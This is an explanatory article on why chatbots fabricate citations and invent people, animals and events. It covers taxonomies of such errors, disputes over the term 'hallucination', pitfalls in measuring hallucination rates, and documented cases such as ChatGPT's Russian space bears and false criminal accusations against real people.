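# Fabricated citations and invented entities in chatbot output

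## What counts as an invention, and how a chatbot comes to write one

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that converse in ordinary language. They sometimes describe people, animals, events or publications that do not exist, in the same fluent tone as the rest of their answers. Documented cases include Russian bears in space, a pet chicken that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus never had, and many nonexistent journal articles.

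Such output is commonly called "hallucination". The word covers several different failures, and researchers who use it count them in different ways, which makes it harder to find out how often chatbots make things up. It is easier to describe how chatbots produce the text.

### How a chatbot writes

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. A setting called the temperature controls how far the program may stray from the likeliest token, and some leeway makes the prose sound more human, as the philosophers Joe Slater, James Humphries and Michael Townsen Hicks explain in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures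 Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*.

The probabilities come from two stages of training, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe as pretraining and post-training in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In pretraining, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model predicts the text of an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but not yet much of an assistant. Post-training then uses human feedback and other signals to push the model towards helpful answers and away from harmful or false ones. Neither stage adds a separate store of checked facts, so whatever the model has retained about any subject is in the same parameters as its grammar.

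When a chatbot completes the sentence "Albert Einstein's birthday is 14", it gives nearly all of the probability to "March", because the date appears throughout its training text, and the finished sentence is true. If the name is instead that of somebody whose birthday the training text never mentions, the sentence still calls for a month, but nothing favours one over another, so each gets a probability of roughly a twelfth. The program picks one by the same process it used for Einstein. The resulting sentence will be false about eleven times in twelve, but it will be as grammatical and definite as the true one.

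Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The model could have answered "I don't know", which is also a string of tokens, and post-training can make that answer more probable. How probable it becomes depends partly on whether the tests that developers use give credit for it.

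Many chatbots can also search the web. The program sends a query to a search engine and copies text from the results into the model's input, and the model continues from there. If the right month is in that text, it usually becomes much more probable. The model is still predicting, though, and Shao (2025) notes in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that false statements persist in systems with search, even though search improves their accuracy. Chatbots with a search tool also don't always use it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for citations with search switched on, and it answered about one request in twenty from stored knowledge alone.

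### Five failures and where they part

The differences are easiest to see on a single reference. This one is an illustration, and nothing in it exists:

> Halvorsen, M., and Okoye, T. (2014). "Nest sites of the grey wagtail on upland streams." *Journal of River Birds*, 12, 41–58.

A chatbot's citation is correct when the authors, article and journal are all real and the chatbot gives the reference unchanged.

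A *corrupted reference* is a citation to a real publication with a wrong author, title, year, journal or identifier, such as 2016 instead of 2014 or Okafor instead of Okoye. It is a nuisance, but a reader who searches for the title online will still find the article.

If we restore the details and change only the title, to "Winter diet of the grey wagtail on upland streams", which neither author wrote, the names, journal and volume are still real and the reference looks no worse than before. But there is no such article, so this is a *fabricated reference*. The court decisions that ChatGPT supplied for a lawyer's brief in 2023, as recounted in Scientific American, belong in this category too. The test is whether the details, taken together, still identify one real publication. "Nesting sites of grey wagtails in upland streams" passes because it is plainly a garbled version of the real title.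 Other cases are a judgement call, such as a real title with the wrong authors, journal and year.

Rao and Callison-Burch avoid that judgement by labelling each field of a citation separately. They call a value "substituted" if it comes from another real paper and "fabricated" if it has no traceable source. They distinguish the two because a substituted value suggests that the system fetched the wrong record, while a fabricated one suggests that it had no record.

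An *invented entity* is a person, animal, event, organisation or work that a chatbot presents as real but that does not exist. The *Journal of River Birds* would be one if no publisher had ever issued it, and so would M. Halvorsen if there were no such person. A fabricated reference is a special case in which the invented entity is a publication. It deserves its own name because a reader can check a catalogue for a publication but not for, say, a pet chicken.

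If a chatbot cites Halvorsen's real article correctly but adds "Halvorsen withdrew the article after a complaint of plagiarism," when no withdrawal took place, it has made a *false claim about a real person*. This category overlaps with the others. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. Kalai did write a dissertation, and a reader could still find it, so by the test above these are corrupted references. They are also false claims about Kalai, and someone who checks only whether a work of that title exists would call them fabricated.

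The last kind of failure is *a real source that does not support the claim*. The reference is correct, but the chatbot attaches it to a sentence such as "Grey wagtails now nest mainly in city drains" when the article contains nothing about this. Checking that the article exists won't catch the error; somebody has to read it. Shao gives a case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's piece about microscopic bees powering computers. The page existed and did describe the bees, but the summary presented the joke as fact.

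### The dispute over names

"Hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perceptual experience without an external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces that history and cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent use of the word for AI. The main argument for keeping the word is that everyone already uses it. Kalai and colleagues use it in their title, though they note that hallucination in AI "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience".

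Slater, Humphries and Hicks think the word "hallucination" is misleading. In Scientific American, they give the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger that is not there because his normally reliable eyesight fails. A language model has no comparable normal mode, since it produces true and false sentences by the same process of prediction. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object that only something with conscious perception can hallucinate, and that writing is a kind of action, not perception. They also suspect that companies like the word because it hides a weakness in their product.

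"Confabulation" is the psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with a false story, without meaning to deceive. The technology journalist Benj Edwards proposed it as the better metaphor, and it fits the birthday example, in which the chatbot filled a gap with something plausible. Pantsar and Fabry reply that people who confabulate in this sense seem to remember an episode from their own past, whereas a chatbot has no such past.

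Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, object on more practical grounds that the word fits only some of the errors. They propose asking the same question in about ten wordings. If one of them brings out the right answer, the information was available all along, and the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from an old trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. If every wording brings a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation. The distinction is useful because rephrasing can fix an illusion, while a confabulation usually requires new information. But the classification depends on how many wordings are tried, since an eleventh might bring out the right answer and show that a supposed confabulation was an illusion.

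Slater, Humphries and Hicks propose the term "bullshit", which they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar cares enough to hide the truth. On this view a chatbot bullshits even when what it writes is true, which fits the birthday example, where the same process had two different outcomes. Pantsar and Fabry reply that Frankfurt's bullshitter still has an agenda and a program has none. The term also covers every sentence a chatbot produces, so it cannot distinguish the ones about articles nobody wrote. The proposal relies, too, on the empirical claim that there is little reason to connect the output with any internal representation of the world, which researchers can test by examining the models' internals.

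That leaves "error", or "factually incorrect", which Pantsar and Fabry prefer because it attributes no mind to the machine. Kalai and colleagues also treat hallucinations as a special case of error, but because this lets them apply the existing mathematics of errors in machine learning. The term is too broad, however, since it also covers misspellings and miscounted letters. It also doesn't indicate how confident the answer sounds, which Kim and colleagues consider essential, because "I'm not sure, but maybe June" at least warns the reader. Only 35 per cent of the research papers on hallucination that they audited defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 agreed that one should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, though only four had done so in their own work.

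The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, grants that a program has no intentions but argues for the word "lie" anyway, because new users will understand it at once. The word works very well as a warning, but it doesn't help with measurement, which requires deciding what to count.

### What a hallucination rate is a rate of

Rao and Callison-Burch report that earlier studies found rates of hallucinated citations from 14 to 95 per cent. The rates vary partly because models and tasks differ, and partly because the studies defined hallucinated citations differently and used different denominators.

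The rate of fabrication or error depends on the unit counted. If a conference has 1,000 papers with 40 references each, and 60 fabricated references are scattered over 50 of the papers, then 0.15 per cent of the references are fabricated and 5 per cent of the papers contain a fabricated reference. Both figures are correct, though the second is over thirty times the first. Real data show the same effect. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, 1.8 per cent of the individual fields were fabricated and 16.4 per cent were wrong, incomplete or missing, yet 49.1 per cent of the citations had at least one of these flaws. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7 per cent of the o3 model's claims were incorrect and 22.0 per cent of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim.

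Unanswered questions cause more confusion still. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult factual questions to dozens of models, without search, and told the models to answer only if confident. Their hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions left unanswered).

Correct answers do not appear in it. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has failed to produce the right one. Here is what their published percentages imply, per 100 questions, for xAI's Grok 4 and for Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models:

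| | Grok 4 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39 | 16 |
| Wrong | 39 | 22 |
| Unanswered or partly correct | 22 | 62 |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 39% | 22% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 64% | 26% |
| Wrong, out of answers either correct or wrong | 50% | 58% |

Haiku does far better on the official rate, in the second-last row, because it usually declines to answer. When both models answer, a user should trust Haiku's answer slightly less.

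Reporters sometimes misstate this rate. The newsletter item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defined it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54 per cent accuracy and a rate of 88 per cent, which would add up to 142 per cent of answers. The model gave wrong answers to 88 per cent of the questions it did not get right, or about 40 per cent of all questions. The news site The Decoder correctly read the figure as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, repeats the correct definition for the October 2026 version in *All evaluations*. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, likewise uses only incorrect responses as the denominator.

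Other tests divide the number of hallucinations by all questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8 per cent of the items acceptably. Llama hallucinated on 30.0 per cent and abstained on nearly a third, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7 per cent and abstained on fewer than 3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues divide by only the unsuccessful items, which would turn these hallucination rates into 49 and 96 per cent.

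The wording of the question also matters. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. The hallucination rate was 33.4 per cent when the question was what a concept meant, which takes its existence for granted, and 16.2 per cent when the question was whether it existed. Automatic checkers can also mislabel statements as hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 statements that a checker had flagged and found that 284 were hallucinations, 235 were the checker's mistakes, and most of the rest were differences between sources.

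Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used three formulas to score models' attempts to say who wrote 9,108 papers. The formulas weigh invented and omitted names differently, and one gives a score of zero when a list contains invented names but omits nobody. The scores differed, but the ranking of the papers hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.95 for every pair of formulas (1 would mean identical order). Rankings are less reliable when the formulas score unanswered questions differently, which makes Grok 4 and Haiku swap places.

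## Invented bears, an invented pet chicken and invented people

To see what chatbots' inventions look like, one has to read the answers, because a rate only measures how often inventions occur. A few answers have become famous, usually without the questions that produced them, and those questions matter a good deal.

### Forty-nine bears

In 2023 Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, asked ChatGPT "How many bears have Russians sent into space?" The correct answer is none. ChatGPT estimated about 49 since 1957. Smith asked for the bears' names and got seven: Alyosha, Ugolek, Zvezdochka, Strelka, Belka, Pushinka and Vladimir. When he asked for references, ChatGPT linked to a National Geographic article that supposedly covered all the bears, but the link returned an error.

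Smith published the exchange in Mind Matters' *Internet Pollution*, together with two more links that he got by asking again. One led to the technology site CNET, and its address contained the words "russian space bears". The other had the form of a New York Times address from 30 November 1992 and ended in "two bears orbiting earth for 15 years". Neither page existed. A dead link alone proves little, since newspapers move their pages, but in this case there was no event to report. The addresses still look plausible in form, and the New York Times does build its addresses from a date, a section and a few words of headline. The wording is implausible, because it implies that two bears had been in orbit since about 1977.

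The names are more revealing, because anyone can check them against the history of the Soviet space programme. The programme flew dogs on short rocket flights from 1951 and in orbit from November 1957, starting with Laika.

| Name in the answer | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Belka | A dog that orbited the Earth in August 1960 and came back alive |
| Strelka | Belka's companion on the same flight |
| Pushinka | One of Strelka's puppies, which Nikita Khrushchev gave to the Kennedy family in 1961; she never flew |
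| Zvezdochka | A dog that made one orbit in March 1961, less than three weeks before Yuri Gagarin's flight |
| Ugolek (usually Ugolyok) | A dog that spent about 22 days in orbit in 1966 |
| Alyosha | None of the dogs that reached orbit; it is a pet form of the man's name Aleksei |
| Vladimir | None of the dogs that reached orbit; a common man's name, and that of the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov |

Four of the seven names belonged to dogs that flew, one belonged to a puppy of theirs, and two were unrelated. ChatGPT's answer would be passable if it said "dogs" instead of "bears". The starting year is right for dogs in orbit, and the figure of 49 is about right, since the Soviet programme flew several dozen dogs.

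In other chats, though, Smith got 5, 52 and various other numbers of bears, with more invented names and references. If ChatGPT had picked up a false report about 49 bears in training, 49 would probably keep coming back. Numbers that change from chat to chat look more like the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek gave Kalai. Smith also writes that, at the time, no page on the internet mentioned 49 Russian space bears or bears with these names. That is consistent with ChatGPT having invented them, though a search can miss pages.

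Smith does not report how many chats he held, or whether ChatGPT answered "none" in any of them. He also introduced the bears himself. Asking "how many" allowed for zero but suggested that there were some, and his follow-up about names took the bears for granted. *PhantomBench* found that wording of this kind roughly doubled the hallucination rate for concepts that do not exist. By the time Smith asked about names, the model's input also contained the sentence about 49 bears, so a list of bears' names was the natural continuation. ChatGPT supplied the number, the names and the reading list. It also accepted the premise, which a person with a passing knowledge of Sputnik would probably have rejected.

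### Henrietta

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised language models for years. His favourite example of their failings is a biography in which he has a pet chicken called Henrietta. He writes in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* that a reader sent him the text in 2023. He owns no chicken and no pet named Henrietta.

Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings* reports that Tim Spalding, who shared the text on X, had prompted ChatGPT to write Marcus's biography and mention his pet. Marcus leaves out this detail, which makes it seem that ChatGPT added the chicken to an ordinary biography unprompted.

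If Spalding asked only for a biography, we have to explain why ChatGPT mentioned a pet at all, since biographies of cognitive scientists rarely include one. If he asked for a biography with a pet in it, we only have to explain why ChatGPT chose a chicken and named it Henrietta. Even then, ChatGPT could have answered that it had no information about a pet. Instead, it invented one and credited the chicken with inspiring Marcus.

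A more charitable reading is that someone who asks for a mention of a pet without naming it might well want a playful text in which the writer makes one up. How far this reading holds depends on the exact wording of the prompt, which Freethink paraphrases but does not quote. If the prompt was to "give him a pet," it asked for fiction and the chatbot did not fail, but "mention his pet" would imply that the pet exists.

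On Freethink's account, Henrietta is weak evidence that chatbots add false details to biographies unprompted, but fairly good evidence that they go along with false presuppositions, as they did with the bears. The choice of a chicken is still odd, because a guess based only on which pets are common would have been a dog or a cat. Either something else made a chicken more likely, or the program happened to pick an unlikely word and continued from it. Marcus suspects the source was a children's book with Henrietta in its title, but this is a conjecture about one sentence from a model he could not inspect.

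### A biography with the facts in reach

In the same essay, from May 2025, Marcus describes a false biography of Harry Shearer, the American actor who voices many characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bass player in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. Google's AI Overviews generated the biography, and a professor Shearer knew forwarded it to him. As far as is known, nobody had asked for anything odd.

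The overview correctly listed Shearer's work on *The Simpsons* and his part in *Spinal Tap*, but it named his bass-player character David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. It described Shearer as British, though he is a native of Los Angeles. It also credited him with some part in *Jaws*, which he says he had nothing to do with. It omitted that he co-wrote *Spinal Tap*, which Marcus calls "a rather important credit to omit".

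David Stanhill is an unusual invented entity because he is presented as a character in an existing film but doesn't appear in it. The name may come from David St. Hubbins, the singer in the film, since both names begin with "David St", but nobody has shown that it arose this way.

Shearer's case matters because information about him is so easy to find. Marcus points out that most of the correct facts were in the first screenful of Shearer's Wikipedia page. A lack of text to learn from can't excuse these errors as it might for somebody obscure, especially in a product built on a search engine.

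Search can also introduce falsehoods, as it did with the microscopic bees. In December 2024 Willison searched Google for "encanto 2" and got an overview of a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, with directors, a plot and a release date that had already passed. The film did not exist, and the overview had taken it from a wiki where fans post ideas for sequels they would like to see. Some of Willison's readers objected that the overview was a faithful summary of a bad source, not a hallucination, and he agreed that it was not a classic one. No comparable source is known for David Stanhill. A person reading the two overviews could not tell which one was based on an existing page.

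### Experts and witnesses

Invented people can do more harm than an invented pet because they can appear as sources in news stories. From 2025 onwards, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, repeatedly found stories that cited invented people as EFF experts.

In June 2026 EFF listed five invented people whom a website called News-USA Today had quoted as EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. The site has no connection with the newspaper *USA Today*. EFF tried the contacts on the site and got no answer. On 9 June the site published a story quoting another invented person, "Jared Cohen", as EFF's executive director.

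EFF writer Josh Richman linked to the articles in his post, which Techdirt reprinted with the links. Judging by their web addresses, one article was about police cameras, a subject a reporter might well ask EFF about. Others were about a family whose son had gone missing in Japan and someone's 3D model of a favourite character, subjects that don't require a digital-rights expert. It seems that the process used to produce the articles called for an expert quotation whatever the subject.

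Some of the names also resemble those of real people. Cindy Cohn was EFF's executive director for about a decade, and a real Jared Cohen founded Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google. Mikko Hyppönen is a well-known Finnish security researcher. These resemblances may be chance, but they are similar to the dogs' names among the bears.

EFF suspects AI but can't prove it, and a person in a hurry can invent an expert too. The evidence for AI is stronger in an earlier case. In September 2025 EFF reported that the technology site WinBuzzer had printed invented quotations from two real EFF employees, Corynne McSherry and Eva Galperin, with links to articles neither had written. The site's editor replied that it "must be a case of AI slop", since he used AI tools for research and citations. He had noticed that the tools invented quotations from EFF in particular, but did not know why. In the same post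 EFF described an article in the *Arabian Post* that quoted a "Linh Nguyen" of EFF on neighbourhood policing. Nobody at EFF remembered such a colleague, and a search of the digital-privacy field turned up no one of that name.

Courts have better means of checking, because they can compare an appeal brief's account of testimony with the trial record. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reported for Reuters on Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction. His brief contained police testimony that nobody had given, and the state's Supreme Court found that it came from "wholly fabricated witnesses". Aarons said he had prepared the filing with ChatGPT's help. The court fined him and held him in contempt for failing to verify it.

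### Why it is so often Sarah Chen

Chatbots repeatedly produce the name Sarah Chen, which many real people must also have. Users have noticed Claude using "Dr. Sarah Chen" as the example in professional writing, and 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes several other recurring names. A software developer invented by ChatGPT is often called Marcus Chen. In stories by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the hero is often Elias Thorne, and Thorne is often a lighthouse keeper. The researchers whose work 404 Media covered also found that certain names tend to appear together in a model's output.

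In *AI Names*, Voss sent Claude the same request 100 times, asking for the name of a spaceship pilot in a novel. Claude answered "Kira Voss" 31 times and "Kira Vance" 19 times. Voss had seen his own surname in Claude's output before and at first suspected that Claude had access to it. A web search showed that other people were getting "Voss" as well, so the match was a coincidence.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a larger study, compared the character names produced by 19 models with official birth registers. In English, 18.0 per cent of the named characters were called Elara. Jacob, the most popular name in the American register for 2008, the year used for comparison, accounted for 0.7 per cent of births. Elara was the second most common character name in Spanish, French and German. French was the only one of the four languages in which the models' five most common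 names and the register's top five had a name in common. That name, Leo, accounted for 16.6 per cent of characters but only 0.7 per cent of births.

Those were requests for fiction, so the names deceived nobody. But news articles also name people, and a model that has no real expert to name can use a stock name there too. Finding a Sarah Chen in a dubious article therefore makes it more likely that a chatbot wrote the article. It isn't proof, partly because many real people have that name.

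### A court reporter and his defendants

Martin Bernklau covered trials in the German city of Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how his articles were doing online. He read some of the results aloud in a television report that the video platform alugha translated. One described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau charged with abusing children and wards. Another described a 37-year-old drug addict with a criminal record who had escaped and taken a hostage. According to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the 54-year-old had also confessed and shown remorse. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* adds an undertaker who exploited grieving women. Copilot also gave Bernklau's real address and telephone number.

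The descriptions give Bernklau's age as both 54 and 37, and they seem to combine several different defendants under his name. He told the Australian broadcaster ABC, "They were all court cases I wrote about" (Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick, 2024, *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals*). The match rests on his word, but he is the person best placed to judge it. If he is right, the chatbot may have given the crimes, ages and confessions accurately but attributed them to the wrong person.

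In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computer scientist Simon Thorne presumes that Bernklau's articles were in the training text, where his name appeared near words for crimes. That is plausible, but Copilot also searches the web, so it may have fetched the articles when it answered and mistaken the byline for the name of the accused. The published accounts do not establish which explanation is correct. heise notes that lawyers and judges could have the same problem, since their names also appear beside other people's crimes.

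Bernklau struggled to get the claims removed. Prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint because no real person could count as the author. After a data-protection official contacted Microsoft, the false answers disappeared, but they returned after three days. Bernklau said Microsoft did not respond to his lawyer's cease-and-desist letter. By 22 September 2024, Copilot was giving users a set reply that explained the error and cleared him of the accusations. In November, however, Bernklau told ABC that Copilot and ChatGPT now blocked his name completely. In the most recent report, *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, published by the German broadcaster DW, Ibrahim (2026) writes that the journalist's attempt at legal action initially failed. The report does not name the journalist, but it is evidently about Bernklau.

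### A man with no public record

Arve Hjalmar Holmen of Trondheim, Norway, had never been in the news and had no connection with any crime. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT who he was. It produced a false account in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill a third. In this account, the two boys' bodies were found in a pond near the family home in December 2020, and he was serving 21 years in prison. noyb (2025), a digital-rights group based in Vienna, printed the full text in the complaint it filed for him with the Norwegian data-protection authority.

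As noyb points out, some of this was true. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons. The gap between the two ages was close to the real one, which Holmen took as a sign that ChatGPT had some accurate information about him. The 21-year prison sentence was also plausible, since that is the usual maximum in Norway.

The true details could also have got there in two other ways. One is the conversation itself, since whatever Holmen had typed earlier in the same chat would have been part of the model's input. In BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb says that he had made a number of searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and concedes that they could have influenced the answer.

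The other explanation is luck. About one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim, and guessing that favours large cities will produce Trondheim more often than that. Three sons and a similar age gap are harder to get by chance, and getting all these details right in a single answer would be a considerable coincidence. But the searches that day had produced several different stories, all of them wrong, and a complainant naturally puts forward the one closest to his life. This makes the case poor evidence about what ChatGPT had stored, though the accusation is no less dreadful.

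OpenAI replied that the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT and that web search had since improved accuracy. noyb based its complaint on the European data-protection rule that personal data must be accurate. It asked for an order to delete the false output and correct the model, and suggested a fine. noyb had argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Dublin office made no real decisions, but the Irish regulator became the lead authority. In late November 2026, twenty months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no entry since June 2025.

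### Other accusations, and a crude remedy

ChatGPT described Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, as a convicted criminal, when he had helped to expose wrongdoing at a subsidiary of the country's central bank. He began legal action against OpenAI but dropped it because of the cost, according to Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick. As with Bernklau, the crime was real, but the chatbot misstated the man's role in it.

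Jeffery Battle, an American technologist, sued Microsoft in 2023 after Bing confused him with a man of nearly the same name and attributed to him an eighteen-year sentence for "seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States". The sentence belonged to Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, according to *Defamation in the AI Age*, a survey of such suits by the law firm Haynes Boone. A court sent the dispute to arbitration.

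When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, it produced a false accusation that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters had never worked there. He sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company.

Companies have found it hard to correct one false statement about a person without affecting the chatbot's other output about them, but they can block the name. Willison noted in 2024 that the ChatGPT app stopped with an error when it was about to print certain names, including Brian Hood's, while OpenAI's service for programmers printed them as usual. The block was evidently a filter on the app that left the model unchanged. It also stops the app from giving true information about Hood or anyone else with his name. Courts may come to demand more than blocking names. By June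 2026, a German court had held Google liable for errors in its AI Overviews.

### How far the cases can be trusted

All of these falsehoods fit their context. The bears have Russian names, the people attributed to EFF sound like technology experts, and the Norwegian falsely called a murderer gets a Norwegian sentence. Fluent writing therefore doesn't help readers spot the falsehoods, and a true detail nearby doesn't help much either. Marcus describes the Shearer biography as truth and untruth "intermingled so finely" that an outsider might believe all of it.

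Follow-up questions did not correct the errors. When Smith asked for references, the chatbot invented more material. When Bernklau asked Copilot whether he was a convicted father, it replied that he was a father and that it was unfortunate for "someone with such a criminal past" to have a family. By then, the false statement in each conversation was part of the text the model was continuing.

A false premise in the question can lead a chatbot to invent something, but it isn't necessary. Smith and, on Freethink's account, Spalding asked questions with false premises, while "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" assumes only that there is such a man. A shortage of information isn't necessary either. There was presumably very little about Holmen in any training text, but there was a great deal by Bernklau and about Shearer.

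The collection is nearly worthless as evidence of how often chatbots invent things. People share answers that are funny or appalling, and they don't post screenshots of ChatGPT correctly saying that no bears have been to space. We also do not know how many ordinary biographies contained no invented pet chicken. Most of the cases are single conversations, known from a screenshot or from the account of the person concerned, and in several the prompt is missing or incomplete. They also come largely from the systems of 2023 and 2024, which are very old for this technology.

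A test with a fixed list of questions avoids the selection problem in examples like Henrietta, because the questions are chosen before anyone sees the answers, though it doesn't avoid every other difficulty. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people, the company reported a hallucination rate of 33 per cent for its o3 model in April 2025 and 16 per cent for the older o1. Willison, who quotes the figures, could find no further details of the test, and the denominator is not clear from OpenAI's description.

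Asking new models the old questions would not give a reliable comparison with older models, because the cases are now famous. When Smith later asked Copilot about the bears, it gave the same count of 49 and the same seven names, and three of its four references were discussions of ChatGPT's mistake. A model that answers correctly today may have learned more about space travel, or it may only have learned from discussions of Smith's example.

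## How familiar associations combine into a false statement

Most of the famous inventions combine familiar parts. The bears had the names of Soviet space dogs, and a model gave Harry Shearer the nationality of many other comic actors. Marcus offers a general explanation in the essay about Henrietta and Shearer. On this *association account*, a model joins words and attributes that often occur together in its training text, and some of the combinations are false.

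He argues that much writing repeats the same templates with different words, as in the party game Mad Libs, where players fill in the blanks in a story. The template for a biography is "[Human H] is a [Nationality N] [Profession P] known for [Y]". He says a model fills the blanks with words that tend to occur near the ones already in place. This works for Shearer and *Spinal Tap*, which appear together in plenty of text. But many entertainers are British, so words for entertainers often appear near "British", and the model calls Shearer a "British actor". He adds that nothing checks the finished sentence against the facts, even when they are as easy to find as Shearer's Wikipedia page. Mind Matters' *Insights into why chatbots hallucinate, spewing false information* gives the same explanation for Smith's space bears.

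This explanation is more speculative for Henrietta. Marcus suspects that her name came from a book illustrated by Gary Oswalt, and he suggests that the shared first name was "perhaps enough" to connect her with him. Nobody has traced this connection in the model. A simpler guess is that ChatGPT produced the name because it had already written "pet chicken", and Henrietta is a stock name for hens in English-language children's stories. Anyone could have compared the two guesses in 2023 by asking ChatGPT for biographies of people with other first names, including their pets.

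### Models that learned from chosen facts

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which text ChatGPT learned from, so it is hard to refute an explanation that can draw on any book with the right word in its title. Several research groups have avoided this problem by writing the training text themselves.

A model is more likely to recall a fact that appears often in its training text, as *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) confirmed across many languages. The association account also requires that common facts push out rarer ones, which Zhang, Li and colleagues called "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). When a question contains several conditions, the most common one can make the model overlook the others. When asked to name a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered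 "Kim Jong Un", overlooking the condition "singer".

The same group measured the effect a year later. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial statements, strings of randomly chosen tokens that came in two groups. Statements in both groups shared most of their tokens, but each group had its own distinguishing part and its own correct ending. The common group outnumbered the rare one by between 2 and 100 to 1. The researchers then counted how often a model gave the common ending to a rare prompt, and divided this by how often it gave the common ending where it belonged. The result, R, rose with the logarithm of the ratio P between the groups:

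R = α log(P ÷ P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much error as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. R also rose when the distinguishing part made up less of the prompt and, more surprisingly, when the model was larger. Formulas derived from the artificial text predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English, with an average relative error of 8.0 per cent.

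Bad data cannot explain these errors, because the training text contained no false statements. "True" means little for a string of random tokens, but a common pattern did override a rare one that the model had also seen. Something similar happens in GPT-4o, a full-sized model. When the researchers described a version of Schrödinger's experiment in which the cat is dead when it goes into the box, and asked how likely it was to be alive when the box was opened, the answer was 0 per cent. When they described the contents of the box at greater length, the answer became 50 per cent, which is right for the usual version, where the cat starts out alive.

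Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the "British actor" example in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They wrote profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. They tied surnames to particular attributes, much as surnames in "-kov" suggest a Russian birthplace, and varied how strong the tie was. At a strength of 0.9, nine people in ten have the attribute that goes with their surname, and the others get a random one. The researchers trained the models on half of the profiles and used additional training to teach them to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people.

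As the tie grew stronger, the models recalled fewer facts about people in the training text and refused less often to answer questions about people who weren't in it. Both effects appeared at every size tested, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The drop in refusals matters more for invented biographies, because a surname was enough to get an answer about someone the model had no information on. A guess from the surname would usually have been right in that artificial world, though Shearer is one of the exceptions.

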